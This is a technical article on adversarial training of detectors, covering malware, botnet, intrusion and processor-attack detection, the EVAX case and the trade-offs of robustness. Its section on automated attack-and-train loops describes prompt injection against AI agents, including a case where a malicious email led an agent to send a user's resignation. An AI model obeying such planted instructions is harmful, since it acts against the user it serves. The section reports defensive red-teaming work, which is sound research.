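These perfect scores come without false positive rates, so the retrained detectors may have flagged more traffic of every kind. On Neris, the AUC stayed at about 97%, but AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't rule this out. On Rbot, the AUC started at only 63.52%, so the detector could hardly distinguish ordinary botnet traffic from normal traffic.

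On malware, unrealistic examples made almost no difference. The detector was a random forest, and these are the shares of AIMED's altered malware that it caught:

| Attack examples added to the training data | AIMED malware detected |
|---|---|
| None | 76.25% |
| PGD | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 | 75.75% |
| MoEvA2 without its rules | 75.35% |
| AIMED | 95.24% |

The first four rows differ by at most 16 of about 1,070 test programs, which could easily be chance. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 had no visible effect. MoEvA2's examples didn't help even though all of them obeyed the written rules, so satisfying a list of rules about features was not enough. PGD's examples, none of which obeyed the rules, didn't help either.

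The AIMED row overstates the value of realism because the detector was trained and tested on the same attack. Its 19-point gain may come partly from learning patterns specific to AIMED. Dyrmishi and colleagues had PWWS as a second realistic attack for text, but they had no equivalent for malware.

### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences between the tasks mainly with two measures. The first compares the directions in which two attacks move the same example. If r is the change made by the realistic attack and u the change made by the unrealistic one, their cosine similarity is

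$$\cos(r, u) = \frac{r \cdot u}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

which is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second measure, aggressiveness, describes how far an attack moves an example:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here D is distance, x is the original example, x̂ is the altered one, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. If an attack moves a malware program by 3 units and the nearest correctly classified harmless program is 10 units away, the aggressiveness is 3/10, or 0.3.

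According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, unrealistic examples help when they resemble realistic ones on both measures. Readers can check this claim against the table, whose last column shows the improvement from unrealistic training as a share of the improvement from realistic training, calculated from the results above for TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the improvement |
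|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The malware result fits this explanation, since PGD moved the programs in a different direction from AIMED and not nearly as far, but the results on the other two tasks don't. The two attacks were closer in direction on the tweets than on Neris. They also moved the tweets almost equally far, whereas on Neris the realistic attack moved examples four times as far as the unrealistic one. The tweets should therefore have benefited at least as much as Neris from training on the unrealistic attack, but they got 24% of the improvement and Neris got all of it.

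The two measures therefore only distinguish malware from the other tasks, and malware also differed in other ways. Its detector was a random forest rather than a neural network. The researchers retrained it once on a fixed set, while the neural networks trained on attacks over several passes. PGD needs gradients, which a forest lacks, so the PGD examples came from a separate neural network. Any of these differences could explain why training on attacks that take little compute failed for malware, and three tasks are too few to determine which.

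The numbers aren't fully comparable either. For text, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured direction in the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack probably moves an example towards the other class, however it changes the words. For malware, AIMED's average aggressiveness may depend on a few extreme files. The results include a standard deviation of 629, which presumably belongs to AIMED because it is too large for the attacks with averages near zero.

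Two other observations in the study may help explain these results. On Neris, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. When a detector's main weakness is its reliance on one feature, training on any attack that exploits it can teach the detector to stop relying on that feature. In the text task, the TextFooler examples were more widely scattered than the DeepWordBug examples. The sum of their distances from their centre was 6% to 104% larger, depending on the class. Part of this difference may come from the number of successful examples, since the sum grows with that number too. Low coverage by DeepWordBug would explain why its examples helped only partly and why adding more of them did not help.

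*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024) criticises earlier malware research for studying factors such as realism in isolation. It proposes a framework, Rubik, that also varies the data, the features, the type of detector and the training settings.

Training on a lower-effort version of the attack a detector needs to resist may work better than training on a different attack that takes little effort to generate. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) studied detectors that read a file's bytes directly and found that training on some types of attack also protected against others. A project report on the same work, CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), adds that training on lower-effort versions of an attack usually made detectors more robust to the attack itself. In the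 best case, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 5%. Ordinary data augmentation did not protect against the strongest attacks. The effort of generating attacks remains a problem, and *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* notes that the developer needs many altered programs for testing as well as for training.

### Training against a learned attacker

The 2026 work on REPLICANT holds realism constant and varies how the attacker chooses its changes. REPLICANT, the learned policy described earlier, hides Android malware by inserting code from harmless apps. McFadden and colleagues argue that this method largely meets the four conditions by construction, since the inserted code comes from real apps and the malware keeps all its own code.

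To harden detectors, they used a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector's score s, the detector's confidence that a program is malware. After each insertion, the policy receives the reward

$$R = 5\,(s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}})$$

so it learns to prefer insertions that lower the score most. Hardening takes 15 rounds. In each one, McFadden and colleagues train a new policy against the current detector, collect every distinct program that evades it along the way, add these programs to the training data and retrain the detector. In trials with a fixed amount of policy training, the supply of new evasive programs collapsed after five rounds. They therefore doubled the amount of policy training every five rounds.

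For comparison, they hardened the same detectors with APG, the method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which works on one program at a time and greedily picks insertions according to their effect on the score. Both methods chose from the same 3,143 pieces of code. McFadden and colleagues tested seven detectors, repeated each experiment ten times, and used malware from the two years after the detectors' training period. The table gives the average share of malware that evaded detection:

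| Detector hardened with | Evaded by REPLICANT | Evaded by APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training on REPLICANT's examples gave better protection than training on APG's, even against APG's own attacks. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples. APG is deterministic and reuses a small set of insertions, while REPLICANT's policy tries many combinations as it learns. This comparison is stronger evidence for coverage than the text results, because both sets of examples used the same permitted changes. But the number of examples may also have differed, since REPLICANT's are collected throughout the policy's training and APG's while attacking each program.

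A linear support vector machine accounts for much of the difference in the right-hand column, because it still missed 100% of APG's attacks after being hardened with APG. The other six detectors missed an average of 17.4% of APG's attacks after REPLICANT training and 24.9% after APG training. On two of those six, APG training did slightly better.

Variety helped much less when the attacker gained new transformations. McFadden and colleagues repeated the hardening with only half of the code pieces. When REPLICANT was limited to that half, it evaded the detectors hardened with it 8.7% of the time. With the full set, it evaded them 91.3% of the time. For detectors hardened with APG, the figures were 49.5% and 96.1%. A detector can thus learn to handle many combinations of known changes and still fail against changes missing from its training.

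A detector also needs new training attacks when its other training data changes. In a test over three years, McFadden and colleagues updated hardened detectors every month with 400 recent apps. When these updates included no new attacks, average evasion rose to 19.4%, compared with 0.1% for hardened detectors that were not updated. When each update also included a round of REPLICANT attacks on the new malware, evasion stayed at 0.6%. The attackers reused policies trained at the beginning, so they had not adapted to the updates.

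These results all come from one collection of Android apps. The simulations also applied each code piece's known effect on the features instead of rebuilding every app, so they could miss side effects that vary between apps.

### An order of choice

A developer should settle validity first, then coverage, and only then quantity.

To keep the training examples valid, the developer should first list the changes an attacker could make. They should then remove duplicates and unaltered outputs from the generated examples. Where the label depends on what an object does, they should also test whether each example still works and remove those that don't, or at least test a random sample to estimate how many are broken. Impossible feature vectors can stay if they improve detection of realistic attacks, as they did on Neris. The developer needs some realistic attacks to test this, even if all the training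 examples are easy to generate.

To judge coverage, the developer can train separately on small, equal-sized batches from each candidate attack and compare detection rates on a realistic held-out attack at the same false positive rate. The candidates should include lower-effort versions of a realistic attack. Keeping some transformations out of training entirely is also worthwhile, because the REPLICANT results suggest that detection may drop most on those.

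More examples are worth making only while detection of the held-out attack keeps improving. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help in small numbers, they never will. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, which covers a fourfold increase on two tasks, but it is a good reason to run a small trial before making a large set. They did not vary the number of realistic examples, so their results don't show how many of those a detector needs.

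## Training the detector on generated attacks

After choosing a set of attacks, a developer can retrain the detector on them once, fine-tune an existing detector, or keep generating new attacks against each new version.

### Three procedures

To retrain once, the developer adds a fixed set S of generated attacks to the ordinary training data T and trains the detector from scratch. Let f_θ(x) be the score that a detector with parameters θ gives to an input x, and let the label y be 1 for attacks and 0 for legitimate inputs. The objective is

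$$\min_\theta \Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in T}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{x'\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),1\big)\Big]$$

where ℓ is a loss that grows as the score moves away from the label. This works with any type of classifier, including decision trees. But the attacks in S don't change as θ changes, so they may miss the weaknesses of the new detector.

Fine-tuning starts from a detector that has already had its ordinary training and adjusts its parameters in a limited number of small steps. These steps lower

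$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),1)\big]$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the generated attacks. If λ were 1, the detector could reach the lowest possible loss by flagging everything, so the mix has to include legitimate inputs. Fine-tuning suits large neural networks, which cost too much to train again from scratch.

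In continuous min-max training, the attacks change along with the detector. If L is the legitimate data, M is the original attacks and A(m) is the set of altered versions of m that an attacker could make, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\in L}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),0\big)+\mathbb{E}_{m\in M}\,\max_{m'\in A(m)}\ell\big(f_\theta(m'),1\big)\Big]$$

The maximum picks the version of each attack that the current detector handles worst. Nobody can usually compute it exactly, so training alternates between searching for attacks and adjusting the detector. A generator G with parameters φ can do the searching, but it gives a weaker test than the formula asks for. As long as its outputs stay within A(m),

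$$\max_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{m,z}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(G_\phi(m,z)),1\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{m}\,\max_{m'\in A(m)}\ell\big(f_\theta(m'),1\big)$$

because one set of parameters has to serve every attack. A detector can therefore resist the generator completely and still miss other permitted attacks. The 15 rounds in which McFadden and colleagues hardened Android malware detectors are a coarse version of this procedure, with a new attack policy for each version of the detector.

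In most GAN-based studies, the generator trains against a discriminator, and the detector then trains once on the generator's output. Using a GAN therefore does not make the detector's training min-max.

### Mixing the data and resetting the threshold

The share of generated samples affects both what the detector looks for and how high its scores are. Suppose that the training data contain n_A attacks and n_L legitimate inputs, and that a fraction α of the attacks are generated. As before, h, g and l are the densities of hand-crafted attacks, generated attacks and legitimate inputs. An ideal detector whose score s is the probability that a training input is an attack then satisfies

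$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=\frac{n_A}{n_L}\times\frac{(1-\alpha)\,h(x)+\alpha\,g(x)}{l(x)}$$

Changing the ratio of attacks to legitimate inputs in the training data multiplies the odds the detector gives each input of being an attack by the same number. The inputs keep their ranking, but their scores move relative to a fixed threshold. If a developer doubles the number of attacks and changes nothing else, an input that scored 1/3 now scores 1/2.

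The shift can be large. In *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, Basuki and Kurniasih (2026) cut the legitimate traffic in their training data to 200,000 records to balance the classes, but left 454,265 legitimate records in the test data. The training data had about 2.3 attacks per legitimate record, while the test data had about 0.25. An ideal detector trained on the rebalanced data would give a score of 0.5 to test records with only about a 10% chance of being attacks. Nearly all of this distortion came from discarding legitimate records, since the generated attacks made the training set only 2.27% larger.

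The fraction α affects the ranking itself, and how well the detector copes depends on its design. In the earlier example with two features, the detector trained on hand-crafted attacks ignored the second feature. The table shows what happens as retraining gives that feature more weight, with the false positive rate held at 2.3%:

| Detector | Hand-crafted attacks caught | Generated attacks caught |
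|---|---|---|
| Uses the first feature only | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| Gives both features equal weight | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Gives the second feature three times the weight | 23.1% | 87.7% |
| Flags an input if either of two weighted sums is high | over 95% | over 81% |

The first three detectors each compare a single weighted sum with a threshold, so improving on one kind of attack makes them worse on the other. The last detector has a rule for each kind and avoids most of this loss. The choice of α therefore matters more for simple detectors than for flexible ones, and developers of simple detectors have to try several values and compare detection rates on held-out attacks.

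If every generated sample in the training data is an attack, the detector can use traces of the generator to identify attacks. Adding legitimate samples from the same generator makes those traces useless for telling the two apart. This only makes sense where the label depends on what an input does rather than where it came from.

The developer should also keep old attacks in the training data. Pathak and Dufour's second set of classifiers, trained only on pictures from the newest generators, caught none of the pictures from the original generators.

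The detector's threshold must be reset after every round of training because the scores have moved. This requires legitimate inputs that the detector has not trained on, since it tends to give lower scores to inputs it has already seen. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) set the threshold of one filter to give 1% false positives on held-out harmless data. A larger held-out set makes the true false positive rate more predictable. With 1,000 inputs, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

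### EVAX, a complete example

EVAX (Mirbagher Ajorpaz et al., 2022) detects processor attacks such as Spectre. Processors can block many of these attacks, but the protections slow programs down. In simulations, a common protection called fencing increased running time by 74%. EVAX turned fencing on only when its detector raised an alarm, which cut the overhead to 3.46%.

Its starting point was *PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier detector from an overlapping team. PerSpectron is a perceptron that adds up weighted readings from 106 hardware counters and compares the sum with a threshold. It trained on six known attacks and did well on hand-modified versions, catching all 12 rewritten versions of a Spectre attack, as well as versions slowed down to be less conspicuous. Its AUC was 0.9949.

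PerSpectron did much worse, with an AUC of 0.797, on 1.2 million samples from Transynther, TRRespass and Osiris, three tools that search automatically for new attacks. These tools vary attack code rather than learning from data, so they are not generators in the sense used here, but the gap resembles the one between hand-crafted and generated attacks.

#### Making and checking the samples

During the GAN's training, the discriminator receives counter readings, each paired with the name of an attack type. It should accept real readings with the right name and reject generated readings and real readings with the wrong name. The generator therefore has to produce readings that look real and match the named type.

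A GAN's losses don't show when its samples are good enough. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues therefore used their comparison of counter pairs, expressed as a score, to decide when to stop training. For each pair of counters, they multiply the two readings at each moment and add up the products. The results for all pairs form a Gram matrix, GM. The score compares the matrix of a real attack B with that of a generated one, G:

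$$L_{GM}(B,G)=\frac{1}{4aN^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(GM(B)_{ij}-GM(G)_{ij}\big)^2$$

where N is the number of counters and a is a constant. A low score means that the two attacks have similar patterns.

Suppose a real attack produces readings of (1, 0, 1) on one counter over three moments, (1, 0, 1) on a second and (0, 1, 0) on a third. The Gram matrix entry for the first two counters is 1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 2, and the entries that pair either of them with the third are 0. A generated sample with readings (0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) has different values at two of the three moments but the same Gram matrix, so its score is 0. If the second counter were high only when the first was low, the score would rise.

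Training continued until the score fell to about 0.1. The researchers also inspected one sample of each type by eye before collecting the rest. Neither check proves that a real program could produce the readings, or that such a program would leak anything.

They then generated 257,066 attack samples and 70,000 legitimate ones for each round of testing, added them to the real data, and retrained the detector.

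#### Results

On the 1.2 million samples from the automated tools, EVAX raised the AUC from 0.797 to 0.985, although neither detector had trained on any attacks from those tools. By the same reasoning as for the image detector FeatureLens, a detector with an AUC of 0.985 could still miss up to 30% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

The researchers also tried retraining on the tools' own attacks. Accuracy on the attacks that evaded the earlier detector levelled off at 78%, compared with 93% for EVAX. They report that the remaining attacks no longer leaked any data at 93%.

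In another test, they removed one attack at a time from the data for both the GAN and the detector:

| Attack kept out of training | PerSpectron | EVAX | EVAX after adding the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlushConflict | 63% | 97% | – |
| Medusa | 38% | 98% | – |
| DRAMA | Evaded detection | 99% | – |
| MicroScope | – | Leaked before detection | 99.3% |
| Leaky Buddies | – | Leaked before detection | 99.0% |
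| SMotherSpectre | – | Leaked before detection | 99.7% |

The generator could produce useful variants of the attacks it had learned from, but those variants did not cover the last three attacks. The detector caught these three once it was trained on real samples of each, so the counters contained enough information to detect them.

The false alarm rate is harder to judge because the paper gives it per instruction, not per reading. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues report about four false alarms per million instructions, or more precisely 0.034 per 10,000. If the detector takes one reading every 10,000 instructions, it wrongly flags 3.4% of readings. EVAX can tolerate this because a false alarm only slows the processor for a while, but an antivirus program that deleted 3.4% of legitimate files would be useless.

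#### Data or features?

EVAX differs from PerSpectron in its features as well as its training data. It reads 145 counters, including 27 existing ones that PerSpectron does not use and 12 new ones. The researchers designed the new counters by finding strong connections inside the trained generator and combining the counters involved, so that each new counter responds only when both of its inputs are active. A perceptron cannot compute such combinations itself because it gives each reading a fixed weight regardless of the others.

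The 78% plateau suggests that the features mattered a great deal. Low coverage is an unlikely explanation when a detector trains on attacks from the same tools it is tested against and more examples stop helping. More likely, a single weighted sum of those features could not separate the attacks from legitimate programs. Generated samples alone would not remove that limit, but new features could. Separating the effect of the features from that of the generated data would require training one detector with PerSpectron's 106 features on the generated data and another with EVAX's 145 features on the original data.

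A test on deeper networks provides some evidence that the generated data also helped. A 16-layer network's accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across the tests with traditional training, and from 0.95 to 0.99 with EVAX training. Going from 16 to 32 layers without the generated data brought no improvement. The traditional and EVAX versions had the same network design, but it is unclear from the description whether they used the same counters.

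### Network studies that test on their training attack

EVAX used one source of attacks for training and another for testing. Several recent studies of network intrusion used the same source for both, which makes large improvements easier to obtain and harder to interpret.

In *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025) retrained an XGBoost detector once. Their dataset contains about 13 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices, in nine attack classes and one legitimate class. They added altered copies of the training records, made with the one-step gradient attack FGSM:

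$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here J is the detector's loss and ε is the size of the change. Accuracy on altered test records rose from 39.4% to 94.6%, close to the 95% on unaltered ones. The study tests no other attack, so the result is little evidence that the detector became harder to fool in general.

The study's method gives further reasons for caution. XGBoost consists of decision trees, which provide no useful gradient, and Gurung and colleagues do not explain where their gradient came from. FGSM's formula also uses the true label y, so it may push attacks and legitimate records in different directions. A retrained detector could learn to infer the label from the direction of the change, a clue that a real attacker would not provide. The study also altered legitimate traffic, which an attacker trying to evade detection has no reason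 to do.

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained on attacks from both FGSM and a GAN. Their system has two layers. An ensemble of seven classifiers examines the traffic first, and an autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct legitimate traffic then checks whatever the ensemble lets through. They report these detection rates with and without each component:

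| System | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 72.42% | 86.05% |
| Ensemble and autoencoder | 77.80% | 86.23% |
| Ensemble with adversarial training | 90.29% | 99.78% |
| Ensemble and autoencoder with adversarial training | 92.99% | 99.97% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement on both datasets. However, it is unclear what the test data were, because the discussion of these results refers to adversarial attacks, while the conclusion gives almost the same rates for unmodified data.

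If the conclusion is right that the system catches 99% of attacks, the system also raises many false alarms. Its accuracy on unmodified UNSW-NB15 data was 77.71%, so it misclassified about 22% of the records. Very few of those errors could be missed attacks, so nearly all the misclassified records must have been legitimate, which puts the false positive rate at 21% or more.

A simple nearest-neighbour classifier without adversarial training did about as well overall as the full system. On GAN attacks, its F1 score was 76.30% on NSL-KDD and 81.99% on UNSW-NB15, compared with the full system's 77.24% and 79.84%. Soltani and colleagues also describe training on one attack and testing on the other, which would be more informative, but they don't identify in their results which attacks each tested version was trained on.

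The study by Basuki and Kurniasih shows most clearly what can go wrong when the same generator supplies both the training and the test attacks. They trained a GAN on three rare types of attack, added its samples to the training data of five classifiers, and tested the classifiers on more samples from the same GAN. Before the GAN samples were added, every classifier had an F1 score of zero on all three types. Afterwards, every classifier did at least as well on generated attacks as on real ones, and nearly all did better.

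One attack type, infiltration, had only 29 real training examples, too few for the GAN to learn from. The samples it generated were far from the real data by the researchers' measure. The retrained classifiers still recognised those samples, so they must have learned what the GAN's output looked like rather than how to detect infiltration.

A variation on the experiment supports this reading. For infiltration only, Basuki and Kurniasih retrained the classifier on copies of real attacks with a little random noise added, instead of GAN samples. It still missed every infiltration sample from the GAN. They recommend that future tests use an independent generator or a standard attack.

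The extra training data also made the decision tree much less stable. Its false alarm rate on legitimate traffic with small random changes rose from 10–12% before retraining to 37–49% afterwards. The random forest raised no false alarms on this traffic before or after retraining.

A retrained detector can do poorly even on attacks from the generator it was trained on. Pereira, Pelloso and Nogueira, in *Avaliação das CGANs na Robustez de Modelos de Classificação de Ataques*, retrained small neural networks on samples from a conditional GAN. On the IoT-23 dataset, accuracy on generated samples rose from 12.3% to 34.2%. On the TON-IoT dataset, it stayed at about 50%, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from 66.3% to 50.5%. The TON-IoT network was poor even before retraining, since about 79% of the records are attacks and labelling every record an attack would have been more accurate.

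On IoT-23, retraining barely changed accuracy on ordinary data, which went from 99.98% to 99.97%. But average recall over the seven classes fell from 85.6% to 71.3%, or roughly from six sevenths to five sevenths, so the retrained network had probably stopped recognising one class. This could happen with almost no change in accuracy because some classes are tiny, with two of them having only four and five records in a dataset of 54 million. The results on generated samples also contain an error. They list accuracy as 34.2% and recall as 0%, but if recall were zero in every class, accuracy would be zero too.

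### Automated attack-and-train loops

AI companies now use trained attackers to harden their own products, mainly against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document in the hope that an AI system will follow them. The procedure is similar to training a detector, but the model being trained is usually an agent, a system that carries out tasks. It learns to ignore the hidden instructions and continue with the user's task.

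Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini on prompt injections that automated methods had found. The success rate of the old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, but renewed attacks succeeded far more often.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that learns by trial and error which injections work. OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the agent in its Atlas browser against this attacker, prioritizing attacks that the current version fails to resist. This is close to min-max training, but OpenAI also uses successful attacks to improve defenses outside the model, such as monitoring.

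The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a malicious email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the training helped.

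OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) presents a more general attacker trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI used the model to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and considers it too effective to release, according to *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests. An attacker that trains against each new version can still show whether such models are improving when a fixed set of attacks no longer can.

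OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, makes the same point in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

An automated attacker can also produce many attacks that are nearly all alike. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack. The number of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of a loop's progress. Developers can group similar attacks before training and count the groups. They can also test each new version of the detector on attacks from a source outside the loop.

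## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training can lower a detector's performance on clean inputs, raise its false positive rate, weaken its detection of other attacks and require a lot of computation. Developers can often reduce one of these problems by accepting more of another, so they should measure each one separately.

### The two-feature example after retraining

In the earlier example with two features, the mean is (0, 0) for legitimate inputs, (4, 0) for hand-crafted attacks and (1, 3) for generated attacks. If a linear detector's weight vector w has length 1, its weighted sum has a variance of 1 in every class. A threshold of 2 then gives a false positive rate of 2.3% for any such w, and the detection rate for attacks with mean μ is Φ(w·μ − 2).

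Training only on generated attacks turns w towards (1, 3), which gives the second feature three times the weight of the first. This makes w·μ about 3.16 for generated attacks but only 1.26 for hand-crafted ones, whereas equal weights make it 2.83 for both. The table gives the resulting detection rates and, in its last column, the share of all attacks caught if one attack in five is generated:

| Detector | Hand-crafted | Generated | All attacks |
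|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 97.7% | 15.9% | 81.3% |
| Second feature has half the weight of the first | 94.3% | 59.3% | 87.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Second feature has three times the weight | 23.1% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| Two linear rules | over 95% | over 81% | over 92% |

With this mix of attacks, the detector that detects both kinds equally well catches fewer attacks overall than the one that was never retrained. A smaller weight on the second feature works better. The best weight depends on how common generated attacks are, which the developer seldom knows.

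A more flexible detector needs less of a compromise. If a share α of the attacks is generated, the ideal detector ranks inputs by

$$(1-\alpha)\,e^{4x_1-8}+\alpha\,e^{x_1+3x_2-5}$$

where the two exponentials compare each kind of attack with legitimate data. Usually one exponential is much larger than the other and determines the sum, so this detector behaves almost like a pair of linear rules that raises an alarm if either rule does.

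The last row of the table uses such a pair. To keep the combined false positive rate of the two rules at 2.3%, each threshold rises from 2 to about 2.28, so the pair catches slightly fewer attacks of each kind than a detector that specialises in that kind. If the developer left both thresholds at 2, the pair would catch at least 97.7% of one kind and at least 87.7% of the other, but the false positive rate would rise to about 4.3%.

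### False alarms when attacks are rare

A small rise in the false positive rate can add far more false alarms than extra detections. Suppose a company's detector examines a million events a day, including 80 hand-crafted attacks and 20 generated ones. It catches 76 of the hand-crafted attacks both before and after retraining. Retraining raises detection of the generated attacks from 10% to 90%, so the detector catches 16 more a day. But the false positive rate also rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, which adds about 2,000 false alarms a day.

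| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attacks caught, out of 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Hand-crafted attacks caught, out of 80 | 76 | 76 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real attacks | 7.2% | 3.0% |

The company catches 16 more attacks a day and gets about 2,000 more false alarms, or 125 for each extra attack caught. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, the extra ones take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 people.

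Whether 125 false alarms for each attack caught are acceptable depends on what the detector does after an alarm. They might be acceptable for EVAX, which only slows the processor down, but not for a program that deletes the files it flags.

The developer should also check how much of the improvement came from retraining. Lowering the old detector's threshold until it flags 0.3% of legitimate events might catch some of the 18 generated attacks without retraining. Raising the new detector's threshold until it flags only 0.1% would show what the company would gain with no extra false alarms.

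### Why robustness can lower clean performance

The best evidence on ordinary data may be evidence that an attacker can fake. Suppose that 99% of malware and 10% of legitimate programs call function A, which the malware needs. Function B, which opens a print dialog, appears in 80% of legitimate programs and 2% of malware. The two are independent within each class, and an attacker can add B to any program but cannot remove A. (All these numbers are invented.)

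| Rule | False positive rate | Detection, ordinary malware | Detection, malware with B added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if A is present | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Flag if A is present and B is absent | 2% | 97% | 0% |

On ordinary data the second rule is better, because it avoids four fifths of the false alarms and misses only slightly more malware. Adversarial training on malware with B added would push the detector towards the first rule. The detector becomes harder to fool because it gives up a useful but unreliable sign that a program is harmless.

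*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) builds detectors around a function whose output never falls when its inputs rise. Adding features to malware therefore cannot make it look safer, but for the same reason the function cannot count any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. The paper's experiments showed a trade-off between robustness and detection performance across several defences.

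This conflict can sometimes be avoided. If a third function separated malware from legitimate programs as well as B did, and the attacker could not alter it, the detector could ignore B without losing accuracy. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) tested a training method on a standard set of small photographs. Giving more weight to robustness within the method lowered clean accuracy, but the method as a whole improved on earlier ones in both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. A developer who faces a trade-off when tuning one method may therefore still find another that does better on both measures.

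### When clean performance falls and when it doesn't

Training on stronger attacks can cause a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary files. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but an attacker who fools it can send malware to the wrong scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Magika on files with a limited number of altered bytes. Accuracy on ordinary files was 99% without adversarial training, 97% after training on changes of up to 10 bytes, and below 90% after training on changes of up to 15 bytes.

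Attacks that changed more bytes than the training attacks nearly always succeeded. Nasr and colleagues therefore abandoned adversarial training for this system, noting that even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users. Google instead deployed a defence that scrambles the model's input with a secret key.

In the Android study by McFadden and colleagues, hardening also lowered the F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month of testing, by an average of 5.6 points under one training scheme and 3.1 under another. *Improving Robustness of Malware Classifiers using Adversarial Strings* (2021) also reports a loss of ordinary accuracy. It tests two kinds of training example by comparing the robustness of classifiers with similar ordinary accuracy, which is a useful model for other studies.

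Other studies found no loss. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), accuracy on ordinary programs rose slightly after adversarial training. But the hardened models also trained for 15 more iterations than the original, which may account for the rise. Training the original for equally long on ordinary data would show whether it does. *RoMA* (2025), a method for tracing malware to its source, also improved performance on ordinary data. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the AUC of the detector for the Neris botnet hardly changed.

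An unchanged AUC is weak evidence that retraining did not make a detector worse. AUC averages the detection rate over all false positive rates, so detection can get much worse at the low rates most detectors use while the AUC barely changes.

### Resisting one attack but not another

Two detectors that perform equally well on unaltered data can be weak against opposite kinds of attack. Suppose an attack raises one strong feature by 4 on average and each of 16 weak features by 1, and every feature is independent with a variance of 1. Three detectors each use a linear score and have a false positive rate of 2.3%. One attacker can lower every feature by 0.5, and another can lower a single feature by 4.

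| Detector | Detection, unaltered attacks | Every feature lowered by 0.5 | One feature lowered by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 93.3% | 2.3% |
| Weak features only | 97.7% | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| All features | 99.99% | 97.1% | 79.6% |

Many small changes add up against a detector that relies on many features, and one large change defeats a detector that relies on a single feature. Training against only one of these attacks would therefore push the detector towards a design that the other can exploit. The last detector gives half of its squared weight to the strong feature and spreads the rest evenly over the weak ones. It does well against both attacks, though slightly less well against one large change than the detector that uses only weak features.

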